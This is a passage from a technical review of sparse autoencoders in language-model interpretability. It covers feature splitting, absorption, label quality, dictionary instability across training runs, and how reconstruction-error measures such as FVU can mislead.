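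| Features active at strength 1 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is active, its reading is perfect. When A and B are active together, each halves the other's reading. When all three features are active, their directions cancel out and the activation is the same zero vector as when none is active, so no method could recover them from it.

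If A, B and C are each active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of one another, exactly two coincide on 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or about 0.03 percent, of inputs. All three coincide on one input in a million. The resulting errors would barely affect an average over all inputs. But they matter more to someone who wants to detect A, because about 2 percent of the inputs that contain A also contain B or C. That 2 percent assumes the features are independent. In a collection of text where B accompanies A half the time, the reading of A is wrong on at least half of the inputs that contain A.

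A search over combinations of features would find the right strengths for A and B, because no other pair of these features, at any positive strengths, produces the same activation. A standard SAE can't find the right strengths in every case here because it computes only one weighted sum and threshold per feature. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) state the general condition in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Features are recoverable, even if they far outnumber the dimensions, provided that only a limited number are active at once and their directions are distinct enough. An input that combines unusually many concepts may not meet this condition.

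The training data impose another limit. Zhao points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only learns to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them. An SAE trained on text in which every triangle is red might learn a single "red triangle" feature. Nobody could tell from the training text how that feature would respond to a blue triangle.

### One neuron, several datasets

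Researchers encountered this problem before they used SAEs on language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly.

In data from the question-and-answer site Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear but misleading account of the neuron.

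Two annotators looked for patterns in such sets of sentences, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Random directions in activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets, so a pattern among the top sentences is poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

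Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together within it. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and share a subject, whatever the direction represents. Annotators also see patterns that aren't there, some far more readily than others.

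Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within one dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

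Drawing examples from mixed sources guards against the narrowness of a single dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this for neurons that promote a particular next word, and each set of top examples came from at least two kinds of text. However, the paper did not study what the neurons do below their maximum range.

### Labels written from the strongest activations

A dictionary with millions of features is too large for people to label, so language models write most of the labels. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure. A language model receives texts on which a feature has a high value and texts on which it has a low value, and names what the high-valued texts have in common. To score the label, a language model judges whether each text in a sample contains the concept, and researchers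 compare these judgements with the feature's values.

A label written this way describes the feature's strongest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives an early example, a feature that activates mostly on apostrophes. The label "apostrophe" fits its strong activations better than its weak ones, and the feature is inactive on some apostrophes.

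In arithmetic, researchers can check a feature's label against every relevant input. The Anthropic researchers who introduced attribution graphs plotted features' activity for every pair of numbers in an addition problem and found numerous mistakes in the labels they had written from example texts. For instance, they had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 equal 95, but the feature responds only to the first. Few concepts can be checked this completely, and the researchers expect the errors to be worse for something like the many subtly different kinds of refusal.

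Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured label quality for every feature in two SAEs with about 32,000 features each. A language model used each feature's label to predict which of 200 text sequences activated the feature, when half of them did. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, and a quarter scored above 0.8. A typical label therefore helps predict when its feature is active, but predictions based on it are wrong more than a quarter of the time on a balanced test.

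Label scores can also improve while a dictionary gets worse in other ways. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on either random activations or activations chosen to be as diverse as possible. The diverse activations gave better label scores in 79 percent of matched comparisons, but the resulting SAEs preserved the model's predictions less well.

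### Feature splitting

As a dictionary grows, several narrow features often replace one broad one. Researchers call this feature splitting. A "punctuation" feature in a small dictionary may become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one, with none left for punctuation in general.

The reward for using few active features encourages splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) gives the example of two concepts that sometimes occur together. A dictionary with one feature for each concept needs two active features when both are present. A dictionary with three features, for the first concept alone, the second alone and both together, never needs more than one. Splitting therefore lowers the number of active features whenever the concepts occur together, even if the model treats them separately. The paper proposes also counting the information needed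 to describe the extra features. Splitting is then worthwhile only if the concepts occur together often enough.

The resulting features can be very narrow. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that an SAE trained to reconstruct GPT-2 small's activations had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "goes by", "led by" and "Posted by". In the same part of the dictionary, an SAE trained to preserve the model's output had features that responded to "by" in many different contexts.

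The developers of attribution graphs tested how far features had split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Every candidate was active on only some of the prompts, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. Someone who saw only one of the twelve graphs could reasonably label a feature "say 'during'" and then find it inactive on the next prompt, even though the model gives the same answer. The researchers handle this by grouping related features by hand, but different members of a group may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

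Size alone may not have caused the loss of generality. For Haiku, the researchers also increased the penalty on active features as the dictionaries grew, because otherwise more features would have been active at once.

Small dictionaries have the opposite problem, merging several concepts into one feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* describes a feature that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers films. It comes from a dictionary of about 4,000 features trained on text embeddings (vectors that each represent a whole passage). The feature is polysemantic, much like the neurons that SAEs were meant to replace, so what its activity means depends on the passage. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, separate features cover these subjects. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related effect called hedging,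 in which a dictionary with too few features merges concepts that tend to occur together. Hedging increases as the dictionary gets narrower, so researchers who shrink a dictionary to avoid splitting get more merging.

### Feature absorption

Feature absorption leaves a general feature that looks intact but fails to activate on some inputs its label covers, whereas the features left by splitting still do what their labels suggest. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and showed how the training objective produces it.

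Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction *s* and the word "short" by the direction *h*, both of unit length and at right angles. The activation for "short" is *s* + *h*, because the word also starts with S. For other S-words, leave out their own directions and take the activation to be just *s*. For any number *δ* between 0 and 1, an SAE can use these two features:

- a general feature whose strength is the inner product of the activation with *s* − *δh*, and which contributes *s* to the reconstruction
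- a specific feature whose strength is the inner product with *h*, and which contributes *h* + *δs*.

On other S-words, the general feature has strength 1 and the specific one 0, so the reconstruction is *s*. On "short", the strengths are 1 − *δ* and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − *δ*)*s* + (*h* + *δs*) = *s* + *h*.

Both reconstructions are exact for any *δ*, but the total strength on "short" is 2 − *δ*. A penalty on total strength is therefore lowest at *δ* = 1, where the general feature is inactive on "short" and the specific feature supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

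*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that this argument compares only one family of solutions under simplified conditions, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE absorbs features. One simplification is that the specific feature's contribution can grow longer without penalty. Many SAEs fix this length at 1, but the incentive to absorb remains, because full absorption still lowers the total strength on "short" from 2 to √2, or about 1.41.

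Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four known features. The SAEs recovered all four when the features occurred independently, but absorbed a general feature into a specific one when the specific feature occurred only alongside the general one, as "short" does with "starts with S".

Absorption can also be partial. In a version where the general feature's strength varied slightly, the SAE's value for it at full strength was 1.00 when it was present alone, but 0.22 when the specific feature was present too. If the general feature's true strength dropped to 0.75 while both were present, the SAE's value was 0. A feature's value therefore has no fixed meaning, since 0.22 on one input can represent as much of the concept as 1.00 on another.

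### First letters in Gemma 2

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a concept they can check for on every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, ending in a phrase such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activations at "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier based on one direction in the activations. They then compared the probes with features from public SAEs that Google had trained on the same model.

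No SAE's features matched the probes' performance. In one layer 3 SAE, the feature for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's activations that fit the label) with recall (the share of S-words on which it is active). The feature was active on most S-words but not on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. A feature for the word "short" was active instead.

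The "short" feature pointed only weakly towards the S direction, with a cosine similarity to the probe of 0.12, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as strong on "short" as the general feature usually was on S-words, so it supplied about as much of the S direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the right letter by more than 6 logits, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" feature, ablating it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using letter information contained in the "short" feature rather than the general one.

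They then counted such cases automatically. For each letter, they identified the main feature, or several if the letter had split in an ordinary way, for instance into upper and lower case. They then found the words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these features was active. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and affected the answer much more than any other feature did. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

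Absorption occurred in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, including some for Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to SAEs with about 65,000 features and an average of 40 active per token. The rate for BatchTopK, a standard type of SAE, was 0.49. This means that for about half of the words whose first letter a probe could read, the letter's own features were inactive and another feature represented the letter instead.

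The method probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases where several features share the role or where the main feature is only weakened. But first letters may also be unusually prone to absorption, since every common word can have its own feature and always implies its first letter, so the rate for other concepts may not be near one half. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less of it than those trained on 500 million.

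The gaps are hard to see from a label because a label summarises the inputs on which a feature is active. Every top example for the "starts with S" feature starts with S, so a person or a language model will give it that label. The scoring step rarely exposes the problem. If the missed cases make up one in 5,000 of the inputs on which the feature is inactive, a random sample of 100 such inputs will include one only about 2 percent of the time. Researchers can find the gaps if they have a reliable test for the concept, as they do for spelling. They can't search for gaps this way with a concept such as deception, because they have no such test, which is also why they might want to rely on the feature.

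### Features that recur between training runs

If an SAE's features were simply the model's own, the random weights it starts training with should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose tested this with SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once by the directions the features read from and once by the directions they write to. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

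SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their features, and smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

The overlap between dictionaries depends on the method. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, those trained for longer overlapped more, and an older type of SAE was more stable than the TopK type used for the main results. Earlier studies of small SAEs of the older type had found more than 90 percent of features in common. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared features with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After training on 5 million tokens, 2 percent of features closely matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29 percent did. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed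 activations about as well as the reference, so two dictionaries can represent a model's activations about equally well with mostly different features.

Unshared features can be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but the other SAE had no close counterpart. Shared features had better labels on average, though many unshared ones also had good labels. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a second training run would produce the same feature.

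Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model uses. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence for a milder reading, in which the unstable features carry little of the signal and lie in small subspaces that recur across runs. On this reading, the model determines the subspace, and the SAE's random initialization determines which directions within it become features. A claim that the model represents something in that subspace could then be sound, but a claim about a particular feature in it would be partly about the SAE.

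*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports more optimistic results from two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. To explain this, Peng and colleagues propose that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common.

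These figures are consistent with the 30 percent for Llama because they come from a different kind of model and a looser test, which compares only the directions that features write. The 70 percent is also for a small dictionary, whose features the theory predicts will be the common ones. Both studies found that common features tend to be more stable, so the features that change from run to run are disproportionately those that matter on unusual inputs.

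### Hierarchical dictionaries

Absorption and splitting both arise because an ordinary dictionary has no reason to keep a general feature active when a specific one can do its work. Bussmann and colleagues supply a reason by nesting dictionaries inside each other, like Russian dolls. Their Matryoshka SAE has 65,536 features in a fixed order, and it must reconstruct each activation five times, using the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. If *â*(*m*) is the reconstruction from the first *m* features, training minimises

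Σ ‖*a* − *â*(*m*)‖², summed over the five sizes *m*,

plus a minor technical term. Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" is not. If "starts with S" were inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary would lose the S direction and reconstruct the activation badly.

The table compares Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token.

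| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs took about 50 percent longer to train. Their labels scored about as well as those for BatchTopK, and most other measures stayed the same or improved as the dictionary grew, whereas for other types of SAE they often got worse. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 features had a feature for female words that was inactive on "Lily", which had its own feature. The Matryoshka SAE had both a specific feature for "Lily" and a general one that included it.

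This is a large improvement for a small loss of accuracy, and it shows that much of the absorption came from the training objective rather than the model. But the method protects a general feature only if it comes in an earlier group than the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048, every reconstruction can use both, and the original incentive to absorb remains. The smallest dictionaries are also narrow, and hedging is worse in narrow dictionaries. The absorption rates are again for first letters, so they don't show how well the method preserves a concept that nobody knows how to test for.

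*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tries a different way to represent hierarchies. It uses matching pursuit, which repeatedly selects the feature that best fits what the earlier ones have left unexplained. The paper tests this method on artificial data with a known hierarchy, using a setup adapted from the Matryoshka work.

Peng and colleagues suggest that a special structure may not be necessary. In one of their embedding models, the feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, as splitting would predict, but recovered at the largest sizes. The larger dictionaries also used more active features, up to 128 instead of 32. When the researchers raised the limit for the smaller dictionaries to match, the dip disappeared, so the limit on active features may have caused most of the splitting. In Gemma 2, though, Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with many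 active features had first-letter features that missed fewer words but were also active on more words with the wrong letter.

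## The part of a model's activity that features leave unexplained

Even if every feature had a reliable label, a dictionary would describe only the part of each activation that it reconstructs. Attribution graphs show the rest as error nodes. Researchers usually report the size of this unexplained part as one figure for a whole collection of text. That figure can be close to zero even when the dictionary misses much of what varies between inputs.

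### How one direction can dominate the score

The usual figure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If *a* is an activation, *â* its reconstruction and *ā* the average activation, then

FVU = (mean of ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (mean of ‖*a* − *ā*‖²).

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out that an SAE that does worse than this scores above 1. Papers often report 1 − FVU as "variance explained".

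FVU averages over directions as well as over tokens, and directions with more variance count for more. Suppose one direction holds a share *w* of the total variance. Let *F*₁ be the FVU along that direction and *F*₂ the FVU in all the others. Squared errors in perpendicular directions add up, so

FVU = *wF*₁ + (1 − *w*)*F*₂.

If the SAE reproduces the main direction almost perfectly, *F*₁ is close to 0 and

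*F*₂ ≈ FVU / (1 − *w*).

The error outside the main direction is twice the reported figure when *w* is 0.5 and 100 times that figure when *w* is 0.99.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, where *w* is about 0.9989 and the factor 1/(1 − *w*) is about 890. Their SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the variance in this layer. Multiplying the remaining 0.037 percent by 890 gives 33 percent, the share of the variance in all the other directions that the SAEs left unexplained. The formula was accurate to within 0.2 percent on every model Delisle and Tan measured.

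A few tokens can dominate the variance in a model's activity because of massive activations, which are enormous values that the model writes into a few coordinates at a few token positions. These values can be much the same whatever the text is about, and they cause attention heads to attend to the tokens that carry them. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the others have 0. The variance along that direction is 9,900. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 10, an SAE that reproduced only the main direction would explain 99.9 percent of the total, but we could learn nothing from it about the other 99 tokens.

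The table shows how much the two scores differ for seven of the models. Each SAE used at most 64 active features per token.

| Model | Variance in main direction | FVU overall | FVU outside main direction | The same, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 27.8% |
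| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Outside the main direction, the SAE for Llama 3.1 8B is less accurate than the one for Gemma 2 9B, even though its overall FVU is one-eighth as large.

### Taking the direction out

Delisle and Tan address this by handling the main direction separately. They subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back. This lowered the FVU outside the main direction by about a third in Qwen and by 1 to 5 percent in the other models.

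Two thirds of Qwen's gain came from fewer than 2 percent of its tokens, those with the largest activations. On these tokens the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features to rebuild the main direction, which left almost none for the rest of the activation. Removing that direction cut squared error in the other directions by 88 percent on these tokens and by 15 percent on all other tokens. The ordinary SAE's overall score therefore did not reveal how poorly it rebuilt the rest of the activation on this small class of inputs.

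The main direction also distorts rankings of which features matter. An SAE can reproduce it with one feature that points the same way, or with several whose sideways parts cancel out. For example, two features of unit length at 60 degrees on either side of the main direction add up to one unit along it. If a researcher ablates one, nothing cancels the other's sideways part, and the model's predictions get worse. Both features then look important, although another SAE could use a different pair. In Qwen, only 6 percent of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage had a match in an SAE from another training run. After the remedy, 99.5 percent did. Across whole dictionaries, though, the share of features with a match was between 44 and 68 percent with or without the remedy, so massive activations explain only part of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found.

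In the two Gemma models the correction factor is only 3 to 5, and the most important features recur between runs even without the remedy. The problem also depends on the layer and the token position. In the last layer of Pythia 1.4B, the main direction accounts for 11 percent of the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the direction's share from 97 to 3 percent, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7 percent.

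Among SAEs released by other groups, FVU outside the main direction is typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than overall FVU for Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. It is about twice the overall FVU for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times the overall FVU for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations before training. When Delisle and Tan did the same before scoring, by dropping about 0.8 percent of activations in the early and middle layers, the two figures were nearly equal. Readers therefore can't interpret a published FVU without knowing which tokens it includes and whether the researchers rescaled the activations first.

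### Variance is not the same as content

A score corrected for the main direction still measures variance, and a dictionary can explain much of the variance without finding what the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with artificial activations built from known features, a few common and most rare. Four types of SAE each explained 71 percent of the variance. The best one recovered 43 percent of the true features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most frequent ones.

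Directions with a lot of variance can also have little effect on the model's output. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, an SAE trained to reconstruct activations had 593 features clustered around the direction of highest variance, while an SAE trained partly to preserve the model's output had two. Replacing the activation's value along that direction with a value from another input barely changed the output, except at the first token.

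A small part of a model's activity can also have a large effect on its output. In another experiment that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarises, researchers built a set of directions from how strongly small changes in the activations affect later words. They approximated a concept's vector with up to 16 of these directions. The approximation typically captured 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance. When they swapped this part for the corresponding part of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder instead did so on 5 percent. The experiment used a company's private models and has no known replication, but it shows that an SAE could have a low FVU and still miss the part that most affects the model's answers.

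On the three tasks tested in one study, features were no more likely to give a misleading account of prompts with high FVU than of prompts with low FVU. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) calculated FVU for each prompt, using six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B, on copying, subject-verb agreement and IOI. It then compared FVU with two measures of how badly the features' effects, when combined, account for the model's behaviour. The correlations were between −0.11 and 0.03.

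### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error is predictable, so it isn't just random noise and more might be learned from it. They collected about 247,000 activations each from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and ran them through public SAEs. They then fitted linear regressions to predict the error from the original activation, and tested them on activations not used for fitting.

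A weighted sum of the activation's coordinates predicted between 70 and 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length, depending on the model, layer and SAE. The paper's summary figure of over 90 percent is near the top of that range. Predicting the error vector itself is harder because the regression must also predict its direction. The figure for the vector ranged from 15 to 72 percent, which the paper summarises as about half. It is an average that weights every coordinate equally, however much error each contains, so it isn't exactly the share of the total error that the regression predicts.

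The results from Delisle and Tan and from Engels and colleagues are largely independent. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each text and used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, where the main direction has little effect on the score.

The second regression divides the error *e* into a linear part, *Ba*, and a nonlinear part, *e* − *Ba*, where *B* is the fitted matrix and a constant is left out. This division might be informative because a missing feature can produce linear error. Suppose an activation contains three features in perpendicular directions and the SAE has learned only two. Its error is then the activation's component along the third direction, which a fixed matrix can extract every time.

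Now suppose the SAE has learned a feature but returns zero for it below some threshold. The feature occurs equally often at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1, and the SAE returns 0, 0 and 1. The errors are 0, 0.5 and 0. The best straight line through these points is flat, so a linear regression cannot use the feature's strength to predict the error. The SAE itself introduced this nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues propose that real errors have three sources: features the dictionary lacks, a dense part of the activation that no small set of directions can represent, and mistakes the SAE makes with features it has. They suggest that linear error comes mostly from missing features and the dense part, and nonlinear error mostly from the SAE's mistakes.

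Several of their tests support this. As dictionaries grew in the middle layers, with the number of active features held constant, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size, as one would expect if only the linear part contains features still to be learned. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also shrank a little. They then trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for nonlinear error, and labels for its features were about 5 percentage points more accurate. These differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small given that the two parts are supposed to differ in kind.

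They also checked the method on data where they knew the answer. They treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known features, as activations and passed them through the SAE again. They added noise to the input to imitate a dense part and noise to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two sources correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts they had added. The method did not work as expected on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on assumptions about how real features are arranged.

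### The same tokens stay hard

The finding most relevant to coverage is that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 active features per token. They predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error on that token by a single constant. The predictions were good, though less so when the SAEs differed more in size.

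Suppose a small dictionary has errors of 20, 30 and 90 on three tokens, and a larger one reduces each by 30 percent, to 14, 21 and 63. With a tolerance of 25, the larger dictionary covers two of the three tokens instead of one. But the third token, which already had the largest error, is still far above the tolerance, so researchers who trained the larger dictionary to understand that token would be disappointed.

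Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts suggests why. On a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. Each token therefore seems to have its own minimum error. Knowing a token's nonlinear error under a small SAE also slightly improved predictions of its error under a larger one.

Engels and colleagues rule out some simple explanations for why certain tokens are hard, though they don't sort those tokens into kinds. In the first few layers, the word itself predicts the size of the error better than the activation does. In later layers, the word predicts it poorly, as do the length of the activation, the number of active features and how badly the model predicts the next token. The full activation predicts it much better than any of these. In most layers, then, a token is hard because of how the model represents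 it in context, so nobody could list the difficult words to avoid.

The unexplained part depends partly on position in the text. The Gemma Scope developers had found that early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which is why Engels and colleagues excluded them. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated intrinsic dimension of activations, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe them, grew steadily from the start of a passage. Standard SAEs rely on the assumption that activations need about the same number of active features throughout. If the model keeps accumulating information about what it has read, an SAE may have enough active features for the tenth word of a document but too few for the five-hundredth.

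### What the error does to the model

What the SAE leaves out matters more if the model uses it. A 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee suggested that the omissions were unusually harmful. When Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, the next-token probabilities changed much more than when he replaced them with random points at the same distance from the originals.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, obtained the same result but questioned the comparison with a random direction. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a completely random direction mostly misses those with the most variation, so the model is less sensitive to it. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved each activation along the difference between two other activations, which should be a mixture of features the model uses. On average over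 about two million tokens, the effect of this change was generally much closer to that of the SAE's error. The two effects were almost equal in layer 6 but still differed in other layers.

The better comparison makes the errors much less mysterious, but they still affect the model about as much as a realistic change in content of the same size would. Lee and Heimersheim compared averages, so on some tokens the SAE's error could still do far more damage than a typical disturbance.

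Delisle and Tan measured how much the model's prediction loss rose when they replaced its activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. The loss rose by 0.081 in GPT-2 and 0.080 in Gemma 2 9B, so the probability of the correct next token fell by about 8 percent on (geometric) average. The increases were nearly the same even though the overall FVU was 15 times as high for Gemma. In Qwen, handling the main direction separately reduced the increase in loss by 44 percent, from 0.115 to 0.065.

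Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the SAE's error back to the reconstruction and found that each restored the model's performance roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part affects performance even if the SAE created it, because it includes whatever correction would bring the reconstruction back to the true activation.

The activity that features leave unexplained can affect a particular explanation much more than it affects average loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reviews work by Marks and colleagues, who built circuits out of SAE features for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". In Pythia 70M, about 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. But removing the errors in the main stream of activations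 that runs between layers severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough for them to interpret fully had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

The features in the circuit do not work without the errors, and there are two possible explanations. The errors may contain information about whether the subject is singular or plural, in which case the feature circuit is missing part of the mechanism. Or removing the errors may leave activations unlike any the later layers normally receive, so that those layers fail whatever the errors contained. Replacing the errors with those from a sentence whose subject has the other number would help to separate the two explanations. If the model then shifted towards the other verb form, the errors must contain something specific to the subject.

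### Where the error comes from

If dictionaries were simply too small, the remedy would be to train larger ones. This is part of the answer. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the formula

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 *m*^(−0.317),

where *m* is the number of features in the dictionary. It gives 31 percent for 16,000 features and 22 percent for a million. Each ninefold increase in size halves the distance to 18.6 percent, which no dictionary of this kind would get below if the trend continued. The floor is an extrapolation, and it applies to one method at one level of sparsity. A better method might go lower.

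At 16,000 features, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal. Combined with the formula, this suggests that about 12 of the 31 percentage points come from features that larger dictionaries could still learn, about 16 are nonlinear error, and the remaining 3 are linear error that persists at any dictionary size.

If Engels and colleagues are right about what the nonlinear part contains, the SAE's own mistakes would be the largest source of unexplained activity. There is direct evidence that SAEs make such mistakes. In Qwen, most of the error on tokens with massive activations disappeared once the SAE no longer had to rebuild one direction, so the SAE clearly caused that error. Many SAEs also underestimate the strength of correctly identified features. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, though Engels and colleagues found that this accounts for only part of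 the linear error.

Another of their experiments makes the explanation less certain. They kept an SAE's dictionary but chose the active features and their strengths with gradient pursuit, a slower search that adds one feature at a time. If the SAE's errors came from poor choices of features and strengths, this should have removed many of them. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The cause may instead be the directions in the dictionary or the limit on how many features can be active. Some of the nonlinear error may also not come from the SAE at all.

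The remaining possibility is that part of the activation isn't a sum of a few features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a comparison between SAEs trained on GPT-2 small's activations and SAEs trained on random noise with the same number of dimensions. Larger dictionaries steadily reduced the error on the real activations but hardly reduced it on the noise, so a noise-like component in a real model would produce the kind of error floor the formula describes. Models can also represent a quantity as a position along a curve, as one does when it counts the characters in a line of text, and approximating a curve closely takes many separate directions.

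Lubana and colleagues tried to accommodate one kind of dense structure. Their Temporal SAE first predicts as much of each activation as it can from the preceding ones, without any limit on the number of active features, and uses a sparse dictionary only for the new information that remains. It separated slowly changing information from new information better than standard SAEs did, but it didn't reduce the unexplained share. It explained 73 percent of the variance on stories, 79 percent on web text and 75 percent on code, almost exactly the same as a standard BatchTopK SAE.

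If a token stays hard to explain at every dictionary size because the SAE is making mistakes, the model may be doing something simple there, and a better tool could reveal it. If the token stays hard to explain because the activation is dense, no dictionary of sparse features will describe it well. Researchers will then need another kind of description, such as a curve or a prediction from earlier tokens, before they can tell whether the computation is simple.

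## Rare concepts, unfamiliar text and adversarial inputs

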